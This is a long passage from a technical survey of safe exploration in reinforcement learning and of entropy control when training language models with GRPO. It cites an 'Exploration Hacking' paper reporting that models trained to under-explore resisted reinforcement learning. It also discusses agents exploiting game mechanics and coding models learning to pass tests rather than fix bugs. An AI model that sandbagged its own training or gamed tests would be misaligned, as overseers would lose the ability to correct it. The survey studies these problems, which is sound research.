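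A shield works from the agent's first action, but the operator has to supply a safety rule and a model of every part of the environment relevant to that rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of this work for small grid worlds. One command generates the model, and the software computes the shield once, before training. One of its two test environments has a slippery floor beside lava, so even a careful agent may slip. The software therefore calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava, and the operator chooses a threshold for the shield. In the other environment, an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shield assumes that the adversary will make the worst possible moves for the agent, so the agent can learn its task without first learning how to escape.

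The software can generate these models because a grid world is already a program with explicit rules. Nobody has such a program for a busy warehouse or a hospital ward, so operators there would have to build the model by hand or estimate it from data, and any mistakes in the model would carry over to the shield.

### A person who blocks actions

People can often recognise danger without being able to write a model of it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested how far an agent could rely on this ability in three Atari games. Saunders and Sastry watched every frame from the start of training, with the games slowed down so they could keep up. When the agent chose an action they considered catastrophic, they substituted a safe one and penalised the agent. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, which had learned to imitate their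 decisions, took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues defined some: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. An overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment without any skill at the game. Real accidents can be harder to stop, because the decisive mistake may come long before anyone sees the danger.

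Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat part of the first level and score more points, and agents learn to exploit this. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing so, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had presumably seen nothing similar in training, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the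 average rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001. That is a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but still 100 deaths per million frames.

The agent needed a Blocker permanently, even in Pong. Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained agent still attempted the catastrophic action when they turned off its learning, its randomness or both:

| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempts per episode |
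|---|---|---|
| Random, weighted by the policy | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| Random, weighted by the policy | 0 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent kept learning made attempts at the catastrophic action more than six times as frequent. Setting the learning rate to zero cut them by three quarters, and doing both stopped them. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. An operator who turns down exploration to make a learning agent safer could therefore make it less safe, because plasticity can bring back an action the agent had stopped taking.

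The main obstacle is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as follows:

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, which comes to about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A well-behaved agent therefore takes far longer to supervise this way, because the overseer has to wait longer for each example. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges in many separate rooms, the estimate was a year or more.

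They suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator, and calling a person only when an agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. The second idea saves labour only if the program that calls the person never misses a new danger.

Later work on robots automates more of the overseer's job. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most systems that let a person take over from a robot still rely on that person to monitor it, decide when to step in and supply the correct action. *UniIntervene++* gives these decisions to a second agent, which also decides when to hand back control. The person remains as a backstop. The second agent learns at the same time as the robot's policy. Automating these decisions should save many hours, but the operator now has to check two changing systems, including the one meant to catch the robot's mistakes.

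### Mentors, fallback policies and abstention

An overseer who blocks actions has to watch all the time, whereas a mentor can wait until the agent asks for help. Cohen and colleagues responded to their destruction theorem by designing Mentee, an agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor, who then picks its actions.

The more Mentee expects to learn from handing over to its mentor, the more likely it is to do so. It assigns a probability to each possible account of how its environment works, then calculates how much it expects the results of exploratory periods of various lengths to shift those probabilities. This expected shift is called the expected information gain.

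Suppose there are only two possible accounts and a period of exploration would settle which is true. If Mentee considers them equally likely, the expected gain is 0.69. If it is already 99% sure of one, the gain is about 0.06. Mentee therefore asks for help less often as it has less left to learn.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing control to the mentor falls to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both a weak mentor and agents that aim to try everything. But the guarantee covers long-run performance and doesn't limit the harm done before then. Exploration is only as safe as the mentor, who must be available whenever Mentee hands over control.

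A stored policy can stand in for a live mentor. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data. It also learns to model the environment with several neural networks, whose disagreement indicates how uncertain their predictions are. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

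For example, if the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6, it may take an action forecast to add 3 but not one forecast to add 5. The agent does its riskier practice inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in. The agent then receives only the reward the cautious policy would be expected to earn from that point, which encourages it to find safe behavior that earns more.

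Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the environment changes smoothly with known bounds, and that the model's margins of error are accurate. In five simulated tasks, with five runs of each, SOOPER was the only method tested that kept its average cost within the limit throughout training on every task. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled car, which had to steer around three tyres while receiving 60 commands a second. Over five runs, the car stayed within its cost limit and finished with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

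These results are much stronger than those from Safety Gym because the protection applied during training and on real hardware. But the limit is on expected cost over an episode, so it doesn't rule out a single disastrous event. The method also requires someone to reset the system between episodes. Wendl and colleagues name both as problems for future work.

Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that has no mentor and for which one mistake may be irreparable. For each input in a series, the agent either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward falls at a limited rate as the inputs become less familiar. For example, if the reward can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance from a familiar input, committing within a distance of 5 can't lose more than 10.

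The algorithm therefore commits only within a trusted region and stops committing wherever the evidence shows harm. The region is larger for agents that will run longer, because they can absorb larger losses. Liaw and Plaut prove that the average loss compared with the best possible choices shrinks towards zero, provided the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This guarantee allows the agent some mistakes, as long as they are small enough to make up for. It is also much weaker when inputs have many features, because the bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

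They also prove two negative results. If inputs can be extremely unfamiliar, an agent that always commits the first time, as many standard algorithms do, may have an infinite expected loss. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can do well, because an agent that abstains might be missing a reward of 1 each time or avoiding an enormous loss, and it can't find out which by abstaining.

Abstention also requires that doing nothing be safe. A program that sorts invoices can leave a puzzling one for later, but a self-driving car in the fast lane can't safely do nothing. Wendl and colleagues similarly criticize as restrictive an earlier method's assumption that the agent can make an emergency stop in any state.

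### Caution that stops an agent learning

With most of these methods, strict limits can make an agent too cautious to learn its task. Safety Gym's four-legged robot learned to move well without constraints, but with a multiplier added, PPO's average reward on the robot's tasks fell to zero and TRPO's fell to about 5% of the unconstrained PPO level.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, show how this can happen in a small grid world where the agent must cross an island without stepping into the water. An agent that received large penalties early in training came to rate every action in every state as bad. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended, which kept it out of the water but meant it failed to reach the goal consistently. When the researchers gave the agent each square's distance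 from the water, it rated only the squares near the edge as risky and learned to cross.

Operators usually can't supply such distances, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how many steps the agent is from harm and gave its estimates to the agent as an extra input. They tested this on four simulated tasks, including driving in traffic and turning a pen in a robot hand. Agents with the estimates learned faster and had fewer failures than the same algorithms without them. But the second network learns from the agent's own failures, so it can't prevent the first ones. In the pen task, an agent using standard constrained policy optimisation dropped the pen about 6,700 times during training. Reducing that number is useful when drops are harmless, but it isn't enough if the hand is holding a vial of something dangerous.

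Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that, contrary to common belief, enforcing limits during training need not reduce the final reward. They attribute the loss of reward to the way an algorithm approaches the limit. Their method borrows from barrier methods in optimisation, which add a penalty that becomes very steep near the limit and then gradually weaken it. The solution moves through permitted territory towards the best point within the limit, along a route called the central path. Milosevic and colleagues changed the PPO objective to keep the policy near this route, and they report higher rewards and tighter enforcement than existing on-policy methods.

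Pessimistic forecasts can also make an agent too cautious. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods such as SOOPER often add too large a safety margin for uncertainty. Their algorithm, SBSRL, samples several models of how the environment might behave and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within a slightly tightened limit in all of them. As data rule out some of the possibilities, more policies pass.

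SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. Each episode must be expected to yield a minimum amount of new information. If the policy with the highest expected reward already meets this minimum, the agent does no extra exploring. If no safe policy can meet it, the agent stops exploring and keeps the best policy it has found.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They assume that the operator can supply a reasonable first model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe in every environment consistent with that model. In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, SBSRL never violated the limit in five runs of each. A version that checked only the average model violated it in both tasks. On a real car, SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed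 within the limit in all three runs, while the average-model version incurred higher costs. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, so a run could include some collisions and still stay within the limit. The car also used neural networks instead of the statistical models in the proof, so the only evidence of its safety is those three runs.

Agents remain somewhat timid even with these methods. Vignola and colleagues guarantee a nearly optimal result only among policies that the agent can reach through gradual changes that are all safe. If the agent can reach the best policy only by passing through unsafe ones, SBSRL may never find it. The operator would then have to supply a second safe starting point beyond the unsafe policies, for example from a simulator, or accept the risk of letting the agent pass through them.

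## Entropy bonuses and sampling temperature in language model training

In 2019 and 2020, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated how exploration changes when an agent learns how to explore. Hubinger argued that an epsilon-greedy agent is fairly easy to check because its random actions come from a rule outside its policy. If the policy is safe without exploration, the operator only has to make sure that random actions do little harm on average, which is an ordinary engineering problem. With an entropy bonus, one network learns both the exploration and the ordinary behaviour, so the operator can't check them separately.

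Shah grouped the entropy bonus with epsilon. People design both, and with either one, the agent doesn't work out what it would learn by trying something. Both make behaviour vary from one episode to the next, and the training algorithm uses the results. Within an episode, though, a policy can gather information for its own use. Shah's example was OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, which would find out how much health a certain monster had in the current game, because training had randomised such details. If a policy had goals of its own, they would affect only this exploration within an episode. Shah also objected that epsilon-greedy exploration isn't safe in the usual sense, because a random action can lead into a trap. Hubinger accepted the distinction between exploring across episodes and within them, but replied that the claim had only been about safety on average.

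Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, doubted that the distinction between the two kinds of exploration would last. People learn without episodes, and Ray expected episode boundaries to become obsolete for machines too, which would merge the two kinds. Shah answered that it would still matter whether training rewards a particular instance of exploration.

Hubinger's larger worry was that exploration might improve an agent's skill without exposing a wrong goal. For example, an agent trained in mazes where a green arrow marks the exit might learn to look for green arrows. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, exploring helps it find the arrow, but it has no reason to also visit the exit and find out which of the two people wanted. Shah thought that an agent with the right uncertainty about its objective would try to find this out, because the answer would be valuable to it. Hubinger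 didn't think it was obvious how to build such an agent, how to verify that one had been built, or which possible objectives it should consider.

Training a language model mixes the two situations. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing it from the probabilities it assigns to its whole vocabulary. The operator can set the sampling temperature, but the probabilities that temperature adjusts come from the model's weights. If there are only two possible continuations and the less likely one has a 1% chance at a temperature of 1, it appears 2.1% of the time at 1.2 and 0.05% at 0.6. So a person chooses the rule, as Shah said, but the learned policy determines most of the rule's effect, which was Hubinger's concern.

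### Learning from a group of attempts

Developers often train reasoning models on problems with answers that a program can check, such as maths and coding. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Under a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares every attempt with the rest of the group:

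advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt out of eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If four are correct, each correct attempt gets +1 and each incorrect one gets −1.

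If all eight attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. This is the usual outcome on hard problems. A model with a 1% success rate has a 7.7% chance of at least one success in a group of 8 and a 47% chance in a group of 64. Likewise, if the model succeeds 99% of the time on an easy problem, only 7.7% of its groups of 8 contain a failure to compare with the successes.

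A larger group of attempts is more likely to be useful on a particular hard problem, but each attempt is no more informative. At a 1% success rate, 64 attempts at one problem yield 0.47 useful groups on average, while eight attempts at each of eight such problems yield 0.62.

Other parts of the training objective, such as an entropy bonus, may still act on a group with equal rewards. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that the bonus gains relative weight when many groups have zero advantage, which may make training unstable. They therefore leave such groups out. Otherwise, the entropy bonus could have a stronger effect just because the problems were too hard or too easy, even if the operator never changed its coefficient.

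### How training uses up its own randomness

GRPO needs varied attempts but tends to make them more alike. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured their entropy, averaged over tokens. Without countermeasures, entropy fell steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%, so the remaining two thirds of training added little further improvement.

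The cause is mostly that the model already prefers many of the tokens that turn out to be right. Suppose it chooses between two tokens with odds of 90 to 10, which is an entropy of 0.33. If training rewards the likelier token and the odds move to 95 to 5, entropy falls to 0.20. If training rewards the rarer one and the odds move to 80 to 20, entropy rises to 0.50. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, set out all four cases:

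| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct attempt | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong attempt | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Likely tokens make up most of what the model writes, so reinforcing correct attempts lowers entropy on balance and penalizing wrong ones raises it. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. A model trained only on tokens with positive advantages ended with an entropy of 0.015, and one trained only on tokens with negative advantages ended with 0.88. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the loss of entropy to a narrower group, the tokens in correct answers that the model has already mastered. When training excluded tokens the model had given a probability above 99%, entropy rose in all three models tested.

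Falling entropy also tends to cause further falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a model with lower entropy explores less and finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower range of behaviour. In GRPO, near-identical attempts tend to earn equal rewards, which leaves the model less to learn from.

Entropy collapse reduces plasticity as well as exploration. When the model samples a token with probability p, the reward changes that token's score in proportion to (1 − p) × advantage. The factor (1 − p) is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the same advantage has 500 times less effect. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a more general result, that policy entropy limits the size of the gradient. An operator who lets entropy collapse may therefore find the model hard to change by further reinforcement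 learning, even at the original learning rate. The operator can still change it in other ways, such as by training it to imitate supplied answers. If the model gives the next token of such an answer a probability of 0.001, the corresponding factor is 0.999.

### Whether entropy determines performance

Cui and colleagues found that one curve fitted the relationship between entropy and test scores in all their runs:

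score = −a × exp(entropy) + b

The values of a and b depend on the model and its training data, but not on which of the tested algorithms trained it. If a were 20 points and b were 70, the score would be 34 at an entropy of 0.6 and 48 at an entropy of 0.1, and it would reach its ceiling of 50 at zero entropy. Using only the first 36 training steps, Cui and colleagues predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point, which gives an operator early warning that training is about to stall.

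But the curve describes runs in which nobody intervened, so it doesn't show what would happen if an operator prevented entropy from falling. When Jin and colleagues kept a model's entropy near its level before training, its score on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, continued to rise and overtook that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. Better performance therefore didn't require a loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues also found that the correlation between entropy and performance depended on the test. During training on maths, higher entropy went with lower coding scores (a rank correlation of −0.89) and better instruction following (+0.63). *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also lists conflicting findings, including some studies in which deliberately reducing entropy improved performance. Cui and colleagues say their curve may not be universal, since other models and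 training data have produced different patterns.

Collapse may also make a model's confidence less useful to people supervising it. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model generally gave correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. A negative entropy coefficient, which speeds up collapse, made this overconfidence worse, and a positive one reduced it.

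### Why a higher temperature or a fixed bonus seldom lasts

The obvious response to falling entropy is to raise the sampling temperature. He et al. compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. At 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps, and learning eventually stalled. At 1.0, the model started with more variety and had lower test scores early on, but it learned more in the long run, even though its entropy still converged eventually.

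A fixed temperature loses its effect as training pushes the scores apart, as it does when a simpler agent's ratings grow. If the score gap that produces those 99 to 1 odds doubles, the rarer token's share at a temperature of 1 falls from 1% to 0.01%, and a temperature of 1.2 raises it only to 0.05%.

*SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a second reason by separating correct attempts from wrong ones. In ordinary GRPO, entropy fell throughout at every temperature, and changing the temperature shifted the curve only slightly. Among a few extra attempts sampled at a high temperature, correct ones raised entropy and wrong ones lowered it even faster than usual. At a low temperature, the effects were reversed. This agrees with the four cases above, because a higher temperature produces more unlikely tokens, and these raise entropy only if the attempt succeeds. Changing the temperature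 of every attempt therefore has opposing effects on entropy.

A high temperature also damages answers. Reasoning models can write more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so if a higher temperature adds a 0.1% chance of nonsense at each token, an answer of that length will contain about ten nonsense tokens on average. *Let it Calm* (2025) argues that no single temperature solves this, because the need for exploration varies within an answer. In its tests, branching early in an answer, where the model is less certain, gave better results than branching late.

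The effect of a fixed entropy bonus coefficient has varied between experiments, so an operator can't safely copy a coefficient from one project to another. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but the model did no better than with other methods. He and colleagues, using a different model and data, found that 0.005 prevented entropy collapse more effectively than 0.001 and gave better test scores. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a coefficient of 0.01 left the average score almost unchanged, at 51.7 against 51.6 for GRPO without a bonus, and 0.05 lowered it to 47.2.

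A large vocabulary makes an entropy explosion worse. With two actions, entropy can't exceed 0.69, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens it can reach almost 12. The easiest way for a model to get a large bonus is to spread its probability over thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple bonus often leads to this kind of incoherent text.

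### Clipping, reweighting and entropy targets

Later methods change the updates that cause the collapse. PPO and GRPO already limit updates through clipping. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20% relative to the policy that produced the batch, further updates from that batch stop pushing it in the same direction. This restricts rare tokens most, because a token at 90% can rise to 100% while one at 1% stops at about 1.2%. The clip-higher method, from a training system called DAPO, raises only the upper limit, often to 28%. If a token reached its limit in every batch, it would then need about 14 batches instead of 19 to get from 1% to 30%.

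The effects of clip-higher have varied widely between experiments. Jin and colleagues saw entropy rise to 0.54, compared with 0.018 for ordinary GRPO. In *Internalize the Temperature* (2026), entropy under DAPO dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. Cui and colleagues found that clip-higher helped at first but later became unstable. Wang and colleagues tried upper limits of 40% and 50%, which lowered the average score to about 47, about four points below ordinary GRPO.

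Relaxing the lower limit has the opposite effect because it lets training further reduce the probability of unlikely tokens in wrong answers. The number of updates per batch also affects entropy. Jin and colleagues' model had an entropy of 0.12 with one update per batch and 0.018 with four, a more than sixfold reduction. Engineers may make more updates per batch to reuse expensive data, without realising that they are also reducing exploration.

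Cui and colleagues targeted the individual tokens responsible for the loss of entropy. For each token, they multiplied how far its log-probability was above average by how far its advantage was above average. The product is large for likely tokens in successful attempts. The top 0.02% of tokens had a mean of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a small random sample of the tokens with high products out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest products. On a model with 32 billion parameters, Clip-Cov raised the average score from 45.8 to 50.3, and KL-Cov raised it to 52.2.

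It is less clear how much the choice of tokens matters. Jin and colleagues found that Clip-Cov did not improve the average maths score, and ignoring a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages worked about as well. Hao and colleagues report that the calculation behind Clip-Cov poorly predicts entropy changes at individual tokens. Its rank correlation with the measured changes was at most 0.08, against 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula, which also accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position. They use this formula to give less weight to tokens that would sharply raise or lower entropy. On one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average maths score from 44.2 to 48.6.

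Operators can also choose an entropy level and let an algorithm maintain it, much as the older algorithm Soft Actor-Critic tunes its entropy bonus. He and colleagues set a target of 0.2. The bonus's coefficient starts at zero and rises by 0.005 after each step on which entropy is below the target. When entropy is above the target, the coefficient falls by the same amount and the bonus is switched off. In their 7-billion-parameter maths model, entropy generally stayed above 0.2 and test scores rose steadily.

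Jin and colleagues instead adjust the weight of tokens with positive advantages. They lower the weight by 0.05 if entropy is below 0.2 and raise it by 0.05 otherwise, keeping it between 0 and 1. The table compares this with other methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model. "Average score" is the mean percentage of correct attempts on five maths tests, and "solved in 64" is the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

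| Method | Entropy | Average score | Solved in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Adaptive weight on positive advantages, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

These methods clearly control entropy, which varies thirtyfold in the table. The average scores all lie within two points of each other. Wang and colleagues report a larger benefit from their own method, which adds a small number of correct attempts, less than 2% of the total, at an adjusted temperature:

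temperature = 1 + target entropy − current entropy, kept between 0.8 and 1.2

With a target of 0.5 and a current entropy of 0.4, the extra attempts use a temperature of 1.1. If entropy rises to 0.9, they use 0.8. Because only correct attempts count, a higher temperature now reliably raises entropy. The average score rose from 53.0 with a target of 0.25 to 54.8 with 0.5, then fell to 53.5 with 0.75 and 53.1 with 1.0, so more exploration helped only up to a point.

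An adaptive entropy target gives much more predictable results than a fixed coefficient, but the operator still has to choose the target. He et al. used 0.2, Wang et al. got their best results with 0.5, and Jin et al.'s adaptive bonus scored more than two points higher with a target of 0.37 than with 0.2. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* argues that no constant level is enough, because performance depends on how entropy changes during training. Unlike a constraint on actions, an entropy target does not distinguish harmful from harmless variation.

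Operators can also try to keep entropy up by penalising the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself, but the evidence on this method conflicts. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty preserved entropy and made training more stable. Cui and colleagues found that it stabilised entropy but lowered performance. He and colleagues dropped the penalty because it pulled the model back towards the earlier copy and stopped the model from improving.

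If entropy has already collapsed, the operator can restore some of it. *Internalize the Temperature* describes "reheating", in which the model learns to reproduce a smoother version of its own probabilities before reinforcement learning resumes. With reheating, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a higher reward than under DAPO alone. Reheating also worked better than sampling at a higher temperature, apparently because the smoother probabilities became part of the policy and gave later updates a better starting point.

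### Different words, same strategy

All these entropy figures are averages over tokens, and they can be high when the model is only varying its wording. If a model writing a 1,000-token proof picks between two synonyms with even odds in 100 places, the average entropy is 0.069 and there are about 10³⁰ possible texts, all making the same argument. If it instead picks between algebra and geometry with even odds at the first token and always continues the same way from there, the average is only 0.0007, but the model is trying two strategies. An entropy bonus would be a hundred times as large for the synonyms.

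In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to a problem, group those with the same final answer and calculate the entropy over the groups. If eight equally likely responses all end in 12, this semantic entropy is zero, however differently they are phrased. If four end in 12 and four in 15, it is 0.69. But it doesn't identify strategies either, since an algebraic and a geometric proof of the same result fall into one group. On a problem with a single right answer, high semantic entropy means the model often gets it wrong, so Cao and colleagues use it to estimate difficulty and train the model on easy problems before hard ones.

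A better test of variety is how many problems a model can solve at least once in a large number of attempts. Before GRPO training, Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 80% of the AIME 2024 problems within 1,024 attempts. GRPO doubled its accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the share it solved within 1,024 attempts to 73%. With their entropy control, the model solved 87%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to two or four problems, but AIME 2025 showed the same pattern.

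Higher entropy doesn't guarantee that a model will solve more problems when given many attempts. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, clip-higher raised entropy thirtyfold compared with GRPO at four updates per batch. The proportion of problems solved in 64 attempts rose by only 2.5 points in maths and fell by about three points on tests of coding and instruction following.

The model being trained can also try to control how much it explores. According to the abstract of *Exploration Hacking*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, models that researchers trained to under-explore have successfully resisted reinforcement learning.

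Variety of motives is harder still to measure. A coding model might fix a bug because it has learned to make programs work, or because it has learned to pass whatever tests it is given. If both motives lead to the same code, they earn the same reward and have the same token entropy. A higher temperature would produce different code, and perhaps different explanations of it, but wouldn't show which motive the model had learned. Hubinger's maze has the same problem. If the green arrow is at the exit in every training maze, no amount of random turning will produce a reward that distinguishes the goal of reaching the arrow from the goal of reaching the exit. The operator has to include mazes where the arrow and the exit are in different places. Random exploration can then help, because an agent that reaches the exit by chance will be rewarded for it.

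## How the learning rate limits change in an agent

The learning rate scales every update to an agent's weights, so it is the obvious setting for an operator to use to control plasticity. It firmly limits how far the weights can move in one update, but it limits changes in behaviour much less. A high rate also doesn't guarantee that the agent can still learn. For example, a language model whose entropy has collapsed can be hard to change through reinforcement learning, even at the same learning rate as before.

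### From one update to ten thousand

In plain gradient descent, each update moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, so a huge gradient causes a huge move. Engineers often prevent this by clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a chosen maximum. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a maximum length of 1, each update moves the weights by at most 0.00001. After 10,000 updates, the weights can be at most 0.1 from where they started, and they get that far only if every update points the same way.

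A shrinking learning rate can permanently cap the total distance the weights move, because that distance can't exceed the maximum gradient length times the sum of all the rates. If the rate at update t is 0.00001 ÷ t², the sum never exceeds about 0.000016, however long training lasts, but if the rate is 0.00001 ÷ t, the sum grows without limit. The arithmetic is the same as for a shrinking epsilon. The drawback is also the same, in that an agent whose rates have a finite sum might never be able to correct a large early mistake, which is why convergence proofs usually require an infinite sum.

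Developers usually train large networks with Adam or one of its variants. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, rescale the update separately for each weight:

step = learning rate × average recent gradient ÷ √(average recent squared gradient)

If a weight's gradient is steadily 0.001 or steadily 1,000, the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by the full learning rate. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, its average is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. Kingma and Ba show that the learning rate is roughly the most a weight can move in one update, except that a weight whose gradient has always been zero until now can move about 3.2 times as far at their default settings.

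Adam makes the movement of a single weight more predictable than plain gradient descent does, but the total movement across all weights can be large. If each of a billion weights moves by 0.00001, the model moves a total distance of 0.00001 × √1,000,000,000, or about 0.3. One Adam update can move the model three times as far as 10,000 clipped updates of plain gradient descent at the same learning rate. An operator who copies a safe learning rate from one optimiser to another may misjudge the distance the model moves per update by a factor of more than 30,000.

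Clipping gradients does little to reduce this, because multiplying every gradient by the same factor changes the numerator and denominator of Adam's ratio equally, so the step stays the same. If every gradient has a length of 50 and the operator clips them all to 1, Adam moves the weights as far as before. Clipping helps mainly against an occasional gradient that is much larger than the recent ones.

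### Distance in weights and change in behaviour

Operators can infer little about what an agent will do from a limit on how far its weights can move, even an exact one. Suppose an agent rates keeping a file at 5.001 and deleting it at 5.000. Raising the rating for deletion by 0.002 reverses the agent's choice, whereas adding 100 to both ratings leaves the choice the same.

An update can also change behaviour in situations it wasn't about. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how training on one batch of experience alters a network's outputs for states outside the batch. This is the churn that Schaul and colleagues measured in Atari agents. At the rate they found, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its top-rated action about a million times in each state. They define policy change in a state as half the sum of the absolute changes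 in the action probabilities. If the probabilities of two actions move from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, the change is 0.2. A complete switch from one action to another is a change of 1.

Another measure is KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between old and new probabilities, weighted by the old ones. It is 0 if nothing changes and 0.37 if probabilities of 90% and 10% both become 50%. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested what predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, then tested both on unrelated skills. Neither the size nor the number of weight changes predicted forgetting consistently. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task alone, predicted it much better. A curve based on it accounted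 for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models.

The relationship may be looser elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Some models with a larger divergence forgot less. KL divergence is still the more useful quantity to monitor because it measures behaviour.

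### Limits on total drift

Operators have several ways to limit change besides the learning rate:

| Limit | What it restricts | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate with clipped gradients | Distance the weights move | Each update |
| Learning rate with Adam | Distance each weight moves | Each update |
| Number of updates | How often the per-update limits can add up | Whole run |
| PPO clipping | Incentive to keep changing the probability of a sampled action | Each batch |
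| Penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy | Average change in behaviour during training | Whole run |
| Frozen layers or a small adapter | Which weights can change | Whole run |

The penalty is the only one of these that acts directly on how far behaviour has drifted in total. It subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and a reference policy, usually the model as it was before training:

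objective = reward − coefficient × KL divergence from the reference

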